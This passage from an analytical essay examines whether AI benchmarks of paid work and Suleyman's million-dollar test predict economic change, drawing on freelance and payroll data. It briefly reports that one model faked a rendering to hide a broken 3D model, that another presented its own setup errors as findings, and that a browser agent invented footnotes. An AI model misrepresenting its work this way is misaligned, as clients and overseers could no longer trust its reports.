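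GPT-5.5's attempt at the floor plan and bathroom project shows how this can happen. It submitted an attractive picture of the redesigned bathroom, but it had faked the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. To discover this, a judge had to open and examine the 3D file, and current agents are poor at operating that kind of software. A busy client who looked only at the picture might have been fooled too.

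Checking also greatly reduces the time an AI saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a professional needed an average of 404 minutes to complete a GDPval task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. They considered a professional who tries the AI once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. If *M* is the AI's working time, *R* the review time, *H* the time a person needs to do the task and *w* the AI's success rate, the average time per task is

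*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as a person, so *M* was about 4.5 minutes. Its success rate was 39%. The formula gives about 360 minutes, so the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. The AI saves time only if *wH* is greater than *M* + *R*, which here requires a success rate above about 28%. GPT-4o, an older model with a success rate of 12.5%, made the work slower.

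By the same calculation, a client who routinely tried Fable 5 first on RLI projects would have lost time overall, because it succeeded on only 15.8% of them. A client who tried Fable 5.2 first would have saved some time. This assumes that reviewing a project takes the same share of the human working time as it did in GDPval. Reviewing an animation may well be quicker relative to making it, so the success rate needed to save time could be lower. Even so, the automation rate could rise for a while without saving anyone time and then start to save a lot.

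### One organisation's own work

Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff regularly do. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks, mostly from his own job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded that experiment. The new tasks, known as the Epoch Automation Reports, include designing graphics, planning research projects and analysing data. The models had to gather context and use tools as Epoch's staff do.

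Epoch scored each result against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% each, the highest of the six models tested. But Epoch would have rejected any of this work or asked for revisions if an employee had submitted it.

Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. The models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that required judgement.

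*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives the November results, which covered newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models met the contractor standard in analysing a data centre, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research work, the models reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

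A model can average 82% without finishing any task, because a single unmet requirement makes the work unacceptable. If a task has ten requirements and the model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would meet all ten 60% of the time. Real requirements are not independent or equally hard, and the last few may well be the hardest. But the example shows why modest improvements in quality could suddenly make many tasks fit to automate.

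Fable 5.2 completed 41% of the RLI's freelance projects but none of Epoch's tasks, partly because an RLI brief contains everything the AI needs, while Epoch's tasks depend more on context and house style. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch always removes the tasks that AI has mastered, no model will ever pass many of those that remain. Fable 5.2's failure on Epoch's tasks is therefore good evidence that AI still struggles with open-ended research work, but weaker evidence about how much of Epoch's work it can do.

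### How much of the economy the benchmarks cover

Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total, but these are only about one in 19 of the 831 occupations for which OpenAI calculated wages when making the selection. GDPval also leaves out physical tasks, even though an occupation could qualify as digital with up to 40% of its tasks done away from a computer. Its 30 tasks per occupation can hardly represent everything that a lawyer or an account manager does.

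The RLI covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues excluded categories that required physical work, could not be assessed in a browser or took a long time to produce a measurable result. Brand and Burnham conclude that both benchmarks are narrower than their names suggest, because remote labour and GDP include far more kinds of work than the RLI and GDPval cover.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to GDPval for a different reason. They think choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, because the effects of AI are so uneven and many ordinary tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. This is a sensible way to follow the most profitable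 uses of AI but a poor test of general ability, since a system could do very well in these 11 technical fields and badly at most other work.

The RLI is better suited to testing breadth, because a single model has to design jewellery, animate advertisements and draw floor plans. A narrow system built for one of these jobs would fail nearly all the others. But an overall rate of 41.3% could come from fairly even success across the 23 categories or from excellent results in a few of them. The first would be much stronger evidence of general ability, and only the scores for each category can distinguish the two.

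Developers also have good reason to target these tests now that Anthropic lists the RLI among the main results for a new model. The RLI's designers keep 230 of its 240 projects private, while OpenAI has published 220 GDPval tasks and Mercor has published all 480 APEX-Agents tasks. Developers can still train on material similar to the private projects, as they can with ARC Prize's puzzle games. Such material can be cheap, since the RLI's designers bought past projects from freelancers for an average of $41 each.

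### What a finished task leaves out

All three benchmarks give the AI a single set of instructions and judge what it hands in. A freelancer who receives an unclear brief would normally ask the client questions, show a draft and make changes. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required this kind of interaction. The omission doesn't always make the tests easier, since an AI might complete more projects if a client told it what was wrong with the first version. But the tests can't show whether the AI would notice an ambiguous instruction or ask a sensible question.

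Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that involve communication between people, extensive unwritten knowledge or a company's proprietary software. An account manager preparing a quote might know that the client paid late last year, that the warehouse is short of a certain part and that the sales director dislikes discounts. The GDPval version of the task supplies a price list and a request. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files, but Brand and Burnham point out that all three benchmarks still separate the work from a company's policies, processes and strategy. They expect high scores to change office jobs much as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending more time on planning, delegating and checking.

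None of the benchmarks makes an AI deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions over several months. The RLI excludes search-engine optimisation, for example, because a client has to wait to see whether a website rises in the rankings. Employees are often responsible for results like this, and they have to notice and correct earlier decisions that are going wrong. Partly because the benchmarks don't test this, some researchers have put agents in charge of simulated and real shops.

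Rare mistakes also matter more in a continuing job. When experts reviewed the GDPval tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of the failures as catastrophic, meaning that the work would have been harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, for example by insulting a customer or recommending fraud. Since GPT-5 lost at most about 61% of its comparisons, catastrophic failures occurred in at most about one task in 55. The benchmark counts each of these as one loss, the same as a dull but usable report. In a job with one such task every working day, that rate could mean four or five catastrophic failures a year. Newer models may make these mistakes less often, but an employer would need to know the rate before leaving one to work alone.

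## Whether scores on paid work foretell economic change

People often take a high score on a benchmark of paid work as a sign that the economy is about to change, which assumes that the tasks in the test represent the job, that the job consists only of its tasks, that firms adopt AI that works, and that nothing else delays the work once they do. Any of these assumptions can be false however well the AI performs.

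In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI complained that GDPval was falling short as a leading indicator, because models had reached parity with experts on it while the economic effects of AI remained muted. The complaint was a little early, since GDPval was only a few months old and a leading indicator is supposed to move before the economy does. Driverless cars, for example, took 13 years to get from the Urban Challenge to a public taxi service. Ho's explanation for the gap is more persuasive. Researchers need benchmarks they can run quickly and often, so they choose tidy tasks with a clear end, and a lot of ordinary work isn't like that.

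### Three tasks from one job

Ho instead ran the three-task experiment that Epoch later expanded. The tasks were work that he or his colleagues had done. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, about as much effort as he would make in a normal working day.

One task was to rebuild the website for GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation, which has more than forty parameters. Anthropic's Claude Code had the research paper, the original web page and descriptions of the graphs. It quickly built a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the official ones, and some features were missing.

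Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote its own version of a newsletter article Ho had already written, on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions it was supposed to cover. Ho gave about forty comments over two rounds. The revisions solved some problems and created others, and he concluded that he would rather start from scratch.

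The last task, a clerical one, was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and the newsletter platform Substack, which takes Ho about two hours. Claude's browser extension could hardly copy and paste. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

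| Task | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the GATE website | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article on both sites | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho's date for the publishing task agrees with a rough calculation from the figures he gives. The best models then had a 50% success rate on software tasks about five hours long, but METR had found that the equivalent length for work on a visual screen was 40 to 100 times shorter, or about 3 to 7.5 minutes. Both lengths were doubling roughly twice a year. Reaching two hours takes four doublings from 7.5 minutes and a little over five from three minutes, so the task should become feasible sometime in 2028. Ho had no such trend for the article and called that forecast "vibes-based".

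None of these forecasts has reached its deadline yet. The three for 2026 have until 31 December, and the others have deadlines between late 2027 and early 2029. In Epoch's November tests, no model met the standard expected of an employee on any task, which suggests that AI will probably fail Ho's tasks this year too. But those tests used new tasks, and Ho asked only for a result he would be willing to use.

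Three failures would only weakly support Ho's forecasts. If the tasks are independent, his forecasts imply about a 77% chance that all three fail (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9). Someone who gave each task an even chance would have put it at 12.5%, so the result would favour Ho over that person by about six to one. But it would slightly favour someone who thinks AI will never do any of this work over Ho.

Three tasks judged by one person are a small sample, and Ho says they don't cover his whole job. But they expose a weakness in the first assumption. The publishing task was boring for Ho and the hardest for the agents. A benchmark designer looking for expert work would probably never include it, but an AI that can't publish an article can't do Ho's job without help.

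### Why a job is more than its tasks

An occupation can survive even if AI can do many of its tasks. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives several reasons: customers may want to deal with a person, institutions may need someone to hold accountable, and lower costs may increase demand enough for employment to grow.

Suppose AI halves the time a translator needs for each page, and prices fall as a result. If clients order three times as many pages, translators work 50% more hours. If clients order only 20% more, translators work 40% fewer hours. The AI's benchmark score would be the same in both cases, so we can't use it to predict even whether employment will rise or fall.

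The tasks that make up a job also change. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) examined work-related messages sent to ChatGPT. Of the messages about tasks specific to some occupation, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's own. A marketer may now write a small program instead of waiting for an engineer. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) suggests that jobs could broaden in this way while their titles stay the same. A benchmark based on the tasks people in an occupation did in 2025 would miss this change.

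### How quickly firms adopt what works

In May 2025 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a much broader objection, *AGI is not a milestone*, in AI Snake Oil. They argue that the atomic bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of general AI. In their view, no particular level of capability has special significance, and before any level affects the economy, companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments may have to change the law. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread through the economy.

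They also think OpenAI's definition of AGI describes the state of the world rather than a machine, because whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work depends partly on what people allow it to do. An AI can't replace a medical researcher, for example, unless someone lets it run experiments on patients. On this view, nobody can test in a laboratory whether a system meets the definition, and we can only recognise general AI in retrospect.

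That last step goes too far. A hiring trial like the one Mann proposed would show an employer a good deal about whether an AI can do a particular job, long before the rest of the economy adopts it. Their claim about timing is stronger, and it is the part that matters for a benchmark. When a company announces AGI, other firms learn almost nothing about what to do next.

The obvious reply is that people have adopted AI very quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. In 2025, 88% of the organisations surveyed used some form of AI. Revenue at the leading AI companies also grew at historically fast rates. That is better evidence than survey answers because customers had to pay, though the companies' spending on computing also rose steeply.

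Some of generative AI's value may not appear in economic statistics, since many of the tools are free. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it, 54% more than a year earlier.

But most of this adoption involves people asking a chatbot for help, which requires only a browser. The benchmarks test agents that finish work alone, and in 2025 fewer than 10% of organisations had deployed agents in nearly any given business function. That share is probably higher now because agents have improved so much. Even so, the fast spread of chatbots is limited evidence that firms will hand whole jobs to agents equally fast. Access to the best models also doesn't guarantee wide adoption. The United States leads in AI investment but ranked only 24th in adoption, at 28%.

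Another reply is that AI could have large effects before most firms adopt it. An AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, without persuading a hospital or a bank to change anything. If each new model helps the company build the next one sooner, capability could advance a long way while other companies are still learning to use older models.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that research can accelerate without limit, because it needs computing power, real-world data and researchers willing to abandon popular ideas. They admit they could be wrong and want early warning systems for such acceleration. This is a serious concession, since it allows for an abrupt change that the slow adoption described in AI Snake Oil would not delay. GDPval and the RLI don't measure the ability to do AI research. A model could be mediocre at floor plans and animations but excellent at AI research,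 so the early warning would have to come from tests of research.

### When one step holds up the rest

Ho expects automation to shift the hard part of his job from one task to another for some time before it eliminates the job. Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews mainly by thinking of questions. If Claude got better at this, the hard part would be understanding the answers and asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Ho warns that people who reduce a job to one activity and predict when AI will master it will usually expect automation too soon, because the next bottleneck is often hard to see until the previous one is gone.

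Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* summarises a related theory by the economist Philip Trammell. On this theory, tasks belong to sequences, and automation has a significant effect only once AI can do most of the tasks in a sequence. The effects therefore start later than a count of automated tasks would suggest, and then come faster.

An example shows why this might happen. Suppose a report takes ten steps of an hour each, and whenever the AI takes over from a person, the person spends an hour explaining the work and checking the result. An AI that can do every other step saves five hours of work but adds five hours of explaining and checking, so the firm gains nothing. If the AI can do every step except the fifth, it takes over twice and saves a net seven hours. If it can do all ten, it takes over once and saves nine, so the firm's entire gain comes from the last five steps the AI learned to do.

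On Trammell's theory, we should see muted effects alongside high task scores before a large change. We should also see them if no large change is coming, so the muted effects of early 2026 can't tell us whether one is. Even if individual firms change suddenly, the economy could change gradually, because firms and industries would reach the turning point in different years.

### Freelance work

Freelance websites are a good place to look for early effects, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs. The Chinese news article *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (Huxiu, 2026) cites the data company Vollna, which counted more than 2.2 million jobs posted on Upwork in 2025. Posts fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including writing (32%), IT and networking (27%) and translation (20%). Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was reducing activity on contracts of $500 or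 less.

In the first half of 2026, entry-level posts on Upwork fell by 29.3%, while all posts fell by 19.1%, so entry-level posts fell by about 13% relative to the whole market. The relative figure is more useful for judging AI's effect, since Upwork may also have lost clients for other reasons.

Academic studies find smaller effects. *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Qualifications, work history and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would be hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. *Is generative AI a job killer?* (Brookings) describes an earlier study, which found that affected freelancers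 had 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less, and that experienced, higher-priced freelancers did worst.

AI has also created freelance work. OpenAI and Upwork's joint study *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026) found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main figures, using data up to April. Among posts in the same subcategory and month, fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related projects, but advertised hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days if the project was AI-related.

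Multiplying the extra hours by the slightly higher rate gives about 43% more money, which is fairly close to the 52%. This is only a rough check because the figures come from different contracts, but it suggests that clients were mostly paying for bigger projects rather than higher hourly rates. The study also doesn't show that AI caused the difference, since clients with large budgets may be more likely to want AI. Both companies had an interest in the result, as OpenAI sells the technology and Upwork sells access to freelancers.

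Some of the new work is fixing AI's mistakes. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, cites a Guardian investigation that found rapid growth in such listings. InternetUA's *Компанії наймають фрилансерів виправляти помилки ШІ* (2026) adds that the 87% rise was on Freelancer.com and that listings on Upwork rose 70%. It also counts 10,760 of these listings on Freelancer.com between August 2025 and June 2026. One client offered an illustrator about $500 to fix 13 to 15 AI pictures for a children's book, expecting each to take 15 minutes. The illustrator, who charges $65 an hour, declined because good repairs could take far longer.

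### Payrolls

Most people aren't freelancers, so employment records matter more for the economy as a whole. The best source in late 2026 is Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), updated in August, which uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same 25,000 firms over the five years to April 2026. In November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, these firms employed 4.6 million people whose occupations were known. The report ranks more than 730 occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI and compares employment in each fifth of the ranking.

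| Growth in employment per year since November 2022 | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Ages 22 to 25 | 2.0% | −3.8% |

Over nearly three and a half years, the rates for young workers compound to a rise in employment of about 7% in the least exposed occupations and a fall of about 12% in the most exposed. Total employment barely changes because workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, so even a 12% fall across all their jobs would reduce the total by less than 1%. Young workers did worse in occupations where people tend to delegate whole tasks to AI, but their employment had no clear relationship with how much people used AI collaboratively.

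*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), an earlier analysis of ADP records, found a 16% relative decline in employment for young workers in AI-exposed occupations after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employers adjusted mainly by employing fewer people, not by cutting pay. The result held when the researchers left out technology companies and occupations that can be done remotely.

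The cause is still in dispute, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab itself explains. A Danish study found a similar pattern by age, but the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work, and a third finds that some of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT. The Danish result seems the hardest to reconcile with the AI explanation, since firms that promote AI should show a larger effect if AI is responsible. The Stanford sample also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the five years, so it misses any jobs at new companies.

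Surveys show little sign of mass job losses either. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 American workers in which about 3% had lost a job to AI since 2023 and 6% had moved into a role that AI created. But the poll included only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost one and was still looking.

The Stanford researchers also track 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the American economy as a whole. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of this, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two is the growing share of income going to owners of capital instead of workers, but that share was rising long before ChatGPT. Productivity growth was in line with recent years.

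### Which changes a benchmark could have predicted

| Observed change | Could benchmark scores have predicted it? |
|---|---|
| Fewer posts for writing and translation | Largely, because models score well on written work with clear instructions |
| Fewer young workers in exposed occupations | Which occupations, but not which age group |
| Price matters more and reputation less | No, because no client has to choose between freelancers |
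| More work repairing AI output | That AI would make mistakes, but not that clients would pay people to fix them |
| Larger AI-related projects | No, because the benchmarks test existing kinds of work |

The exposure scores behind the Stanford ranking, like benchmark scores, are based on what AI can do with individual tasks. They predicted fairly well which occupations young people would lose ground in, but they don't explain why a 24-year-old programmer would be affected so much more than a 45-year-old one. Employers may give beginners the well-defined tasks that AI does best, or they may find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people.

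The Remote Labor Index (RLI) was a poor guide to the freelance market it came from. Half of its projects were worth $200 or less, well within the range where Upwork said AI was hurting business in early 2026, yet the best model at the time could complete only about 4% of the projects. This is partly because the RLI has many designs and animations, while some of the largest falls in freelance work were in writing and translation. Freelancers can also lose contracts to AI that would fail the RLI, because a client with a small budget may accept work below the test's professional standard, or use ChatGPT for most of the work and do the rest personally.

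GDPval also had a timing problem. The *Canaries* paper found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations was already falling by September 2025, when its data ended. The best model was still slightly below parity with professionals on GDPval at that time. If AI caused the decline, parity was much too high a threshold for predicting it. If remote work or something else caused it, the decline doesn't show that any measure of AI's abilities can predict economic change.

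## The million-dollar test

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman proposed a test in which an AI is given $100,000 and has to make $1 million. Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, was running Inflection AI when he proposed the test, and now heads Microsoft's AI division. Customers judge the AI's work by buying or not buying, whereas researchers who build benchmarks from paid work need someone to judge whether a report or a floor plan is good enough.

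### What the AI has to do

Suleyman's (2023) Modern Turing Test, described in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, requires an AI to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". It must research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and logistics companies, negotiate contracts, and create and run the marketing. People may approve some decisions, open the bank account and sign documents, but the AI does the rest. He thought this would require better planning and a more reliable memory than AI had in 2023, and he wanted a discussion and probably a pause before anyone ran such a system for real.

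Suleyman proposed the test to find out what a machine can do, whether or not it is intelligent. He did not offer it as proof of general AI. He called a system that could pass "artificial capable intelligence", or ACI. His book *The Coming Wave*, in a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Artificial Capable Intelligence*, defines ACI as the point at which AI can achieve complex goals with minimal oversight. He placed it between the AI of 2023 and general AI. He thinks an AI could do a great deal of business through a screen, so a pass would mainly signal that the economy was about to change.

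The terms of the test have loosened. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reported on 6 January that Suleyman had described ACI as the next milestone on the way to AGI. The test was now whether an agent could "legally turn" $100,000 into $1 million, and Suleyman no longer mentioned a retail platform or a time limit.

The time limit is a large part of the difficulty. To grow tenfold, money must grow by about 47% a month over six months, or about 21% a month over a year. With no limit, a fund that earns 7% a year would grow tenfold in 34 years. Hackaday (2023) made a similar objection to the original test, joking that a spreadsheet script could pass by picking mutual funds if it had long enough.

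Suleyman also left open what it means to "make" $1 million. If he meant sales, an AI could reach $1 million without earning anything by buying $100,000 of goods and reselling them at the same price, ten times over. The later wording suggests a final balance of $1 million, which requires a profit of $900,000. Manifold's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, a question on a prediction market that uses play money, required a net income of $1 million within 12 months. The AI had to make the final decisions, and its owners could do only what the law requires a person to do.

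### Forecasts and attempts

Suleyman wrote in July 2023 that a pass could be "as little as two years away". His book was more definite. A passage quoted in a LessWrong *Book review* predicts that an AI would pass the test on Amazon within a year with a few minor human interventions, and probably without any help in three to five years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that September, he stressed that his two-year date also assumed some human oversight.

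His one-year forecast was wrong, and his forecast for full autonomy runs until 2028. In December 2025, almost two and a half years after his first forecast, he expected agents to pass the test within about two years, according to a summary of the podcast *Moonshots EP 216* (2025).

Other forecasters were more doubtful. In January 2025, 57 people on Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* gave a 16% chance of a pass before 2030. In April 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 15% chance of a pass by August 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the Metaculus figure because Manifold's question had a much earlier deadline and stricter terms. Only 11 people had traded on it, and both forecasts predate the large improvements in agents during 2026.

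As of early December 2026, no attempt is known to have met Suleyman's 2023 terms. This is weak evidence that no current AI could, because few people seem to have tried under those terms, and anyone who owned an AI that could reliably multiply money by ten would have a good reason to keep it secret.

The best-known early attempt began four months before Suleyman's article. On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall told the model that it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" with $100 to turn into as much money as possible. *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it* (Mollman, 2023) gives the full instructions, which ruled out illegal activity and manual labour. Fall promised to do whatever the model told him.

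GPT-4 proposed a website that would cover environmentally friendly products and earn commission when readers bought something through its links. The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* lists the early spending as $8.16 for a web address, $29 for hosting and $40 for advertising. Fall's posts drew a large audience, and within four days he said investors had put in about $7,800. A few days later he reported $130 in revenue.

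In *Remember That Guy Who Gave ChatGPT $100 to Start a Business?*, Harrison Dupré doubted that the site had earned even the $130, because it had no advertisements or commission links. Its articles were placeholder text. Fall set the project aside in April, and the site later disappeared.

HustleGPT was a poor test of GPT-4. The model could not use the web itself, so it had to wait for Fall to act, and he described the result as an "AI directed website moving at human speed". If investment counted as making money, the project would have multiplied its $100 by 78 in four days. But the investment was about 60 times the claimed revenue, and it came from people following a popular experiment rather than from customers.

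Publicity also helped later attempts. In Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, the podcast host Peter Diamandis argues that an agent called Truth Terminal has already shown this is possible. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin in 2024. The agent then promoted a joke cryptocurrency to its followers on X, and the value of its wallet rose above $1 million. This result might satisfy the 2026 wording, but Truth Terminal did not design a product, negotiate with a manufacturer or run a shop, so it did almost none of what Suleyman described in 2023.

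Felix, an agent that the entrepreneur Nat Eliason set up in early 2026, came closer to running a business. Its goal was to make a million dollars, and it was about 10% of the way there in early March, according to Bankless' *Building a Million Dollar Zero Human Company with OpenClaw* (2026). The newsletter The Next New Thing later put its total revenue at $177,417. Nearly all of this came from a guide, ready-made agent personas and a marketplace called Claw Mart. According to OpenClaw Report, the guide was a $29 PDF called "How to Hire an AI", so Felix was selling advice on AI agents to people interested in them. It is unclear whether it could have sold products unrelated to AI equally well.

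Polsia, a company that uses agents to build businesses for clients, reported 1,682 businesses and annualised revenue of $1.6 million in March 2026. People still came up with the idea for each business, according to Warner (2026). Polsia's revenue includes the fees clients pay for its service, so it does not show that the businesses make money.

Unsuccessful attempts get much less attention, and nobody knows how many ended without a post. *Day 10*, published under the name of an AI agent called Jarvis, describes the agent's attempt to make $500 in 60 days. After ten days it had six products, more than 30 pieces of content and no revenue.

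### Would a pass be informative?

The first argument for the test is that the work is varied. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Suleyman for 80,000 Hours, called running such a business a very general task because the AI has to do many different things and put them in a sensible order. A mistake in one step also affects the rest. For example, if the AI orders a product that is too heavy, shipping costs may use up the profit however good the advertisements are.

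But e-commerce is only one trade, and thousands of people have published advice on how to succeed at it. Companies sell many of the steps as services. Suleyman suggested that the AI might find a drop shipper, a supplier that sends the seller's orders directly to customers. A developer could build a scaffold around these steps and improve it over hundreds of trial runs. The resulting system might be excellent at online retail but unable to learn an accountant's job.

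Suleyman's expectations also suggest that a system could pass the test without being general AI. In the December 2025 interview, he said that science would be harder for AI than this test, because science requires new knowledge while businesses produce plenty of data to learn from. If he is right, a system could pass well before it could do a scientist's work.

Another advantage is that the test takes place in a real market, which nobody has set up for the AI. A Remote Labor Index project comes with a clear brief and all the necessary files, whereas an online seller has to discover what people want. Suppliers may miss deadlines, and competitors may copy a successful product within weeks. The AI can't rely on memorised answers, because last year's best product may not sell this year.

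The same openness makes much of the result depend on things other than ability. Capital matters, since a seller with $100,000 can survive a failed product that would ruin one with $5,000. Timing matters too. Nolan (2026) describes how Maor Shlomo built Base44, a service that lets people create software by describing it, in four months. It made nearly $1.5 million in revenue within about a month of its launch in February 2025, and the website company Wix bought it for $80 million by June. Shlomo was an experienced founder, but a similar product launched two years later would have faced many more competitors. An AI that chose a popular product in the right month could do far better than an equally capable one that started later.

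Success would also make the test harder for the next AI. *Google DeepMind cofounder says AI can act like an entrepreneur and inventor* (Mok, 2024) reports Suleyman's January 2024 prediction that these abilities would be widely available and very cheap before the end of the decade. If anyone could rent an agent that turned $100,000 into $1 million, thousands of people would, and their agents would compete for the same customers until the profits fell. A better model might then fail a test that an earlier one had passed.

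Supporters can also say that the result is hard to dispute, because an accountant can check a bank balance, which is an advantage over asking experts which report they prefer. But the balance doesn't show who earned the money, and the human help that Suleyman allows could include the hardest part of the work. If only one in ten of an AI's product ideas would sell, and an experienced person approves only that one, the business succeeds even though the AI can't tell a good idea from a bad one. A well-known owner may also bring followers, as Fall and Eliason did. Manifold's rule that the AI must make the final decisions rules out such approvals, but it doesn't stop an owner from bringing followers.

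A fair account would also charge the business for the AI's computing and its human helpers' time. With these costs included and the decisions recorded, a pass would be strong evidence that an AI can complete a long commercial project, but much weaker evidence that it can do most other intellectual work.

### Why a failure shows so little

Most capable people would fail this test. Hackaday remarked that, by this measure, most of us aren't intelligent either. Failing it is therefore almost no evidence that an AI lacks general ability.

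Suppose an observer gives a system a 20% chance of being general. Suppose also that a general system would pass the test 5% of the time and a narrow one 1% of the time. Out of 1,000 systems, 200 are general and 800 are narrow. Ten of the general systems and eight of the narrow ones pass, so a pass raises the observer's belief that a system is general from 20% to 56%. Of the 982 that fail, 190 are general, so a failure lowers that belief only to 19%.

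| Chance that a general system passes | Chance that a narrow system passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 93% | 19% |
| 5% | 1% | 56% | 19% |
| 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |

Failure hardly changes the observer's mind in any row. A pass could be almost conclusive or worthless, depending on how often a narrow system succeeds, whether through skill at retail or luck. The pass rates are made up, but this pattern holds whenever the task is very hard for a general system.

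Unlike a system that fails ARC-AGI-3's games, an agent that fails to make $1 million may have had bad luck in the market, so its records would be more useful than the final result. One agent might design a good product, sell $300,000 of it and then lose its customers to a cheaper competitor. Another might send the whole $100,000 to a fake supplier in the first week. Both fail, but anyone who read their messages and accounts would judge them very differently.

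A single pass would not show that the system is a good investment either. If an AI passes 5% of the time and loses everything otherwise, it returns an average of 50 cents per dollar. It would have to pass 10% of the time to break even.

### Versions that would say more

A lower target would make failure more informative. Suppose the AI only has to earn a profit of $20,000 in six months, and that a general system would succeed 60% of the time and a narrow one 15%. Someone who starts out 20% confident that the AI is general would drop to 11% after a failure, compared with 19% in the original test. A pass would raise their confidence to 50%, slightly less than a pass in the original test would. The lower target is therefore better for someone who wants to learn from either result, though it would attract fewer headlines.

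Repeating the test would reduce the effect of chance. With the original target, and pass rates of 5% for a general system and 1% for a narrow one, the general system would have an 8% chance of failing all 50 attempts, compared with 61% for the narrow one. Fifty failures would lower the belief that a system is general from 20% to 3%, while three or more passes in 50 attempts would raise it from 20% to about 89%.

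Fifty runs would need $5 million at the start, though some of the money would come back. The runs would also have to be fairly independent. Fifty copies of one model might all choose the same product and compete with each other, or all fail because of the same change in a platform's rules. The organisers would have to announce the runs in advance and publish every result, since people have little reason to report their agents' failures.

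Changing the line of business would help most in testing for general ability. Suppose a specialised retail system makes a profit 60% of the time in online retail, as often as a general system, but only 5% of the time in other trades. A profit in retail therefore wouldn't help distinguish them. Now suppose the organisers choose an unfamiliar trade after the developers have finished, such as arranging language courses or renting out equipment. If a general system still succeeds 60% of the time, one profitable run would raise the belief that the system is general from 20% to 75%. Like Ng's employment test, this would show whether the AI can learn work that nobody had prepared it for.

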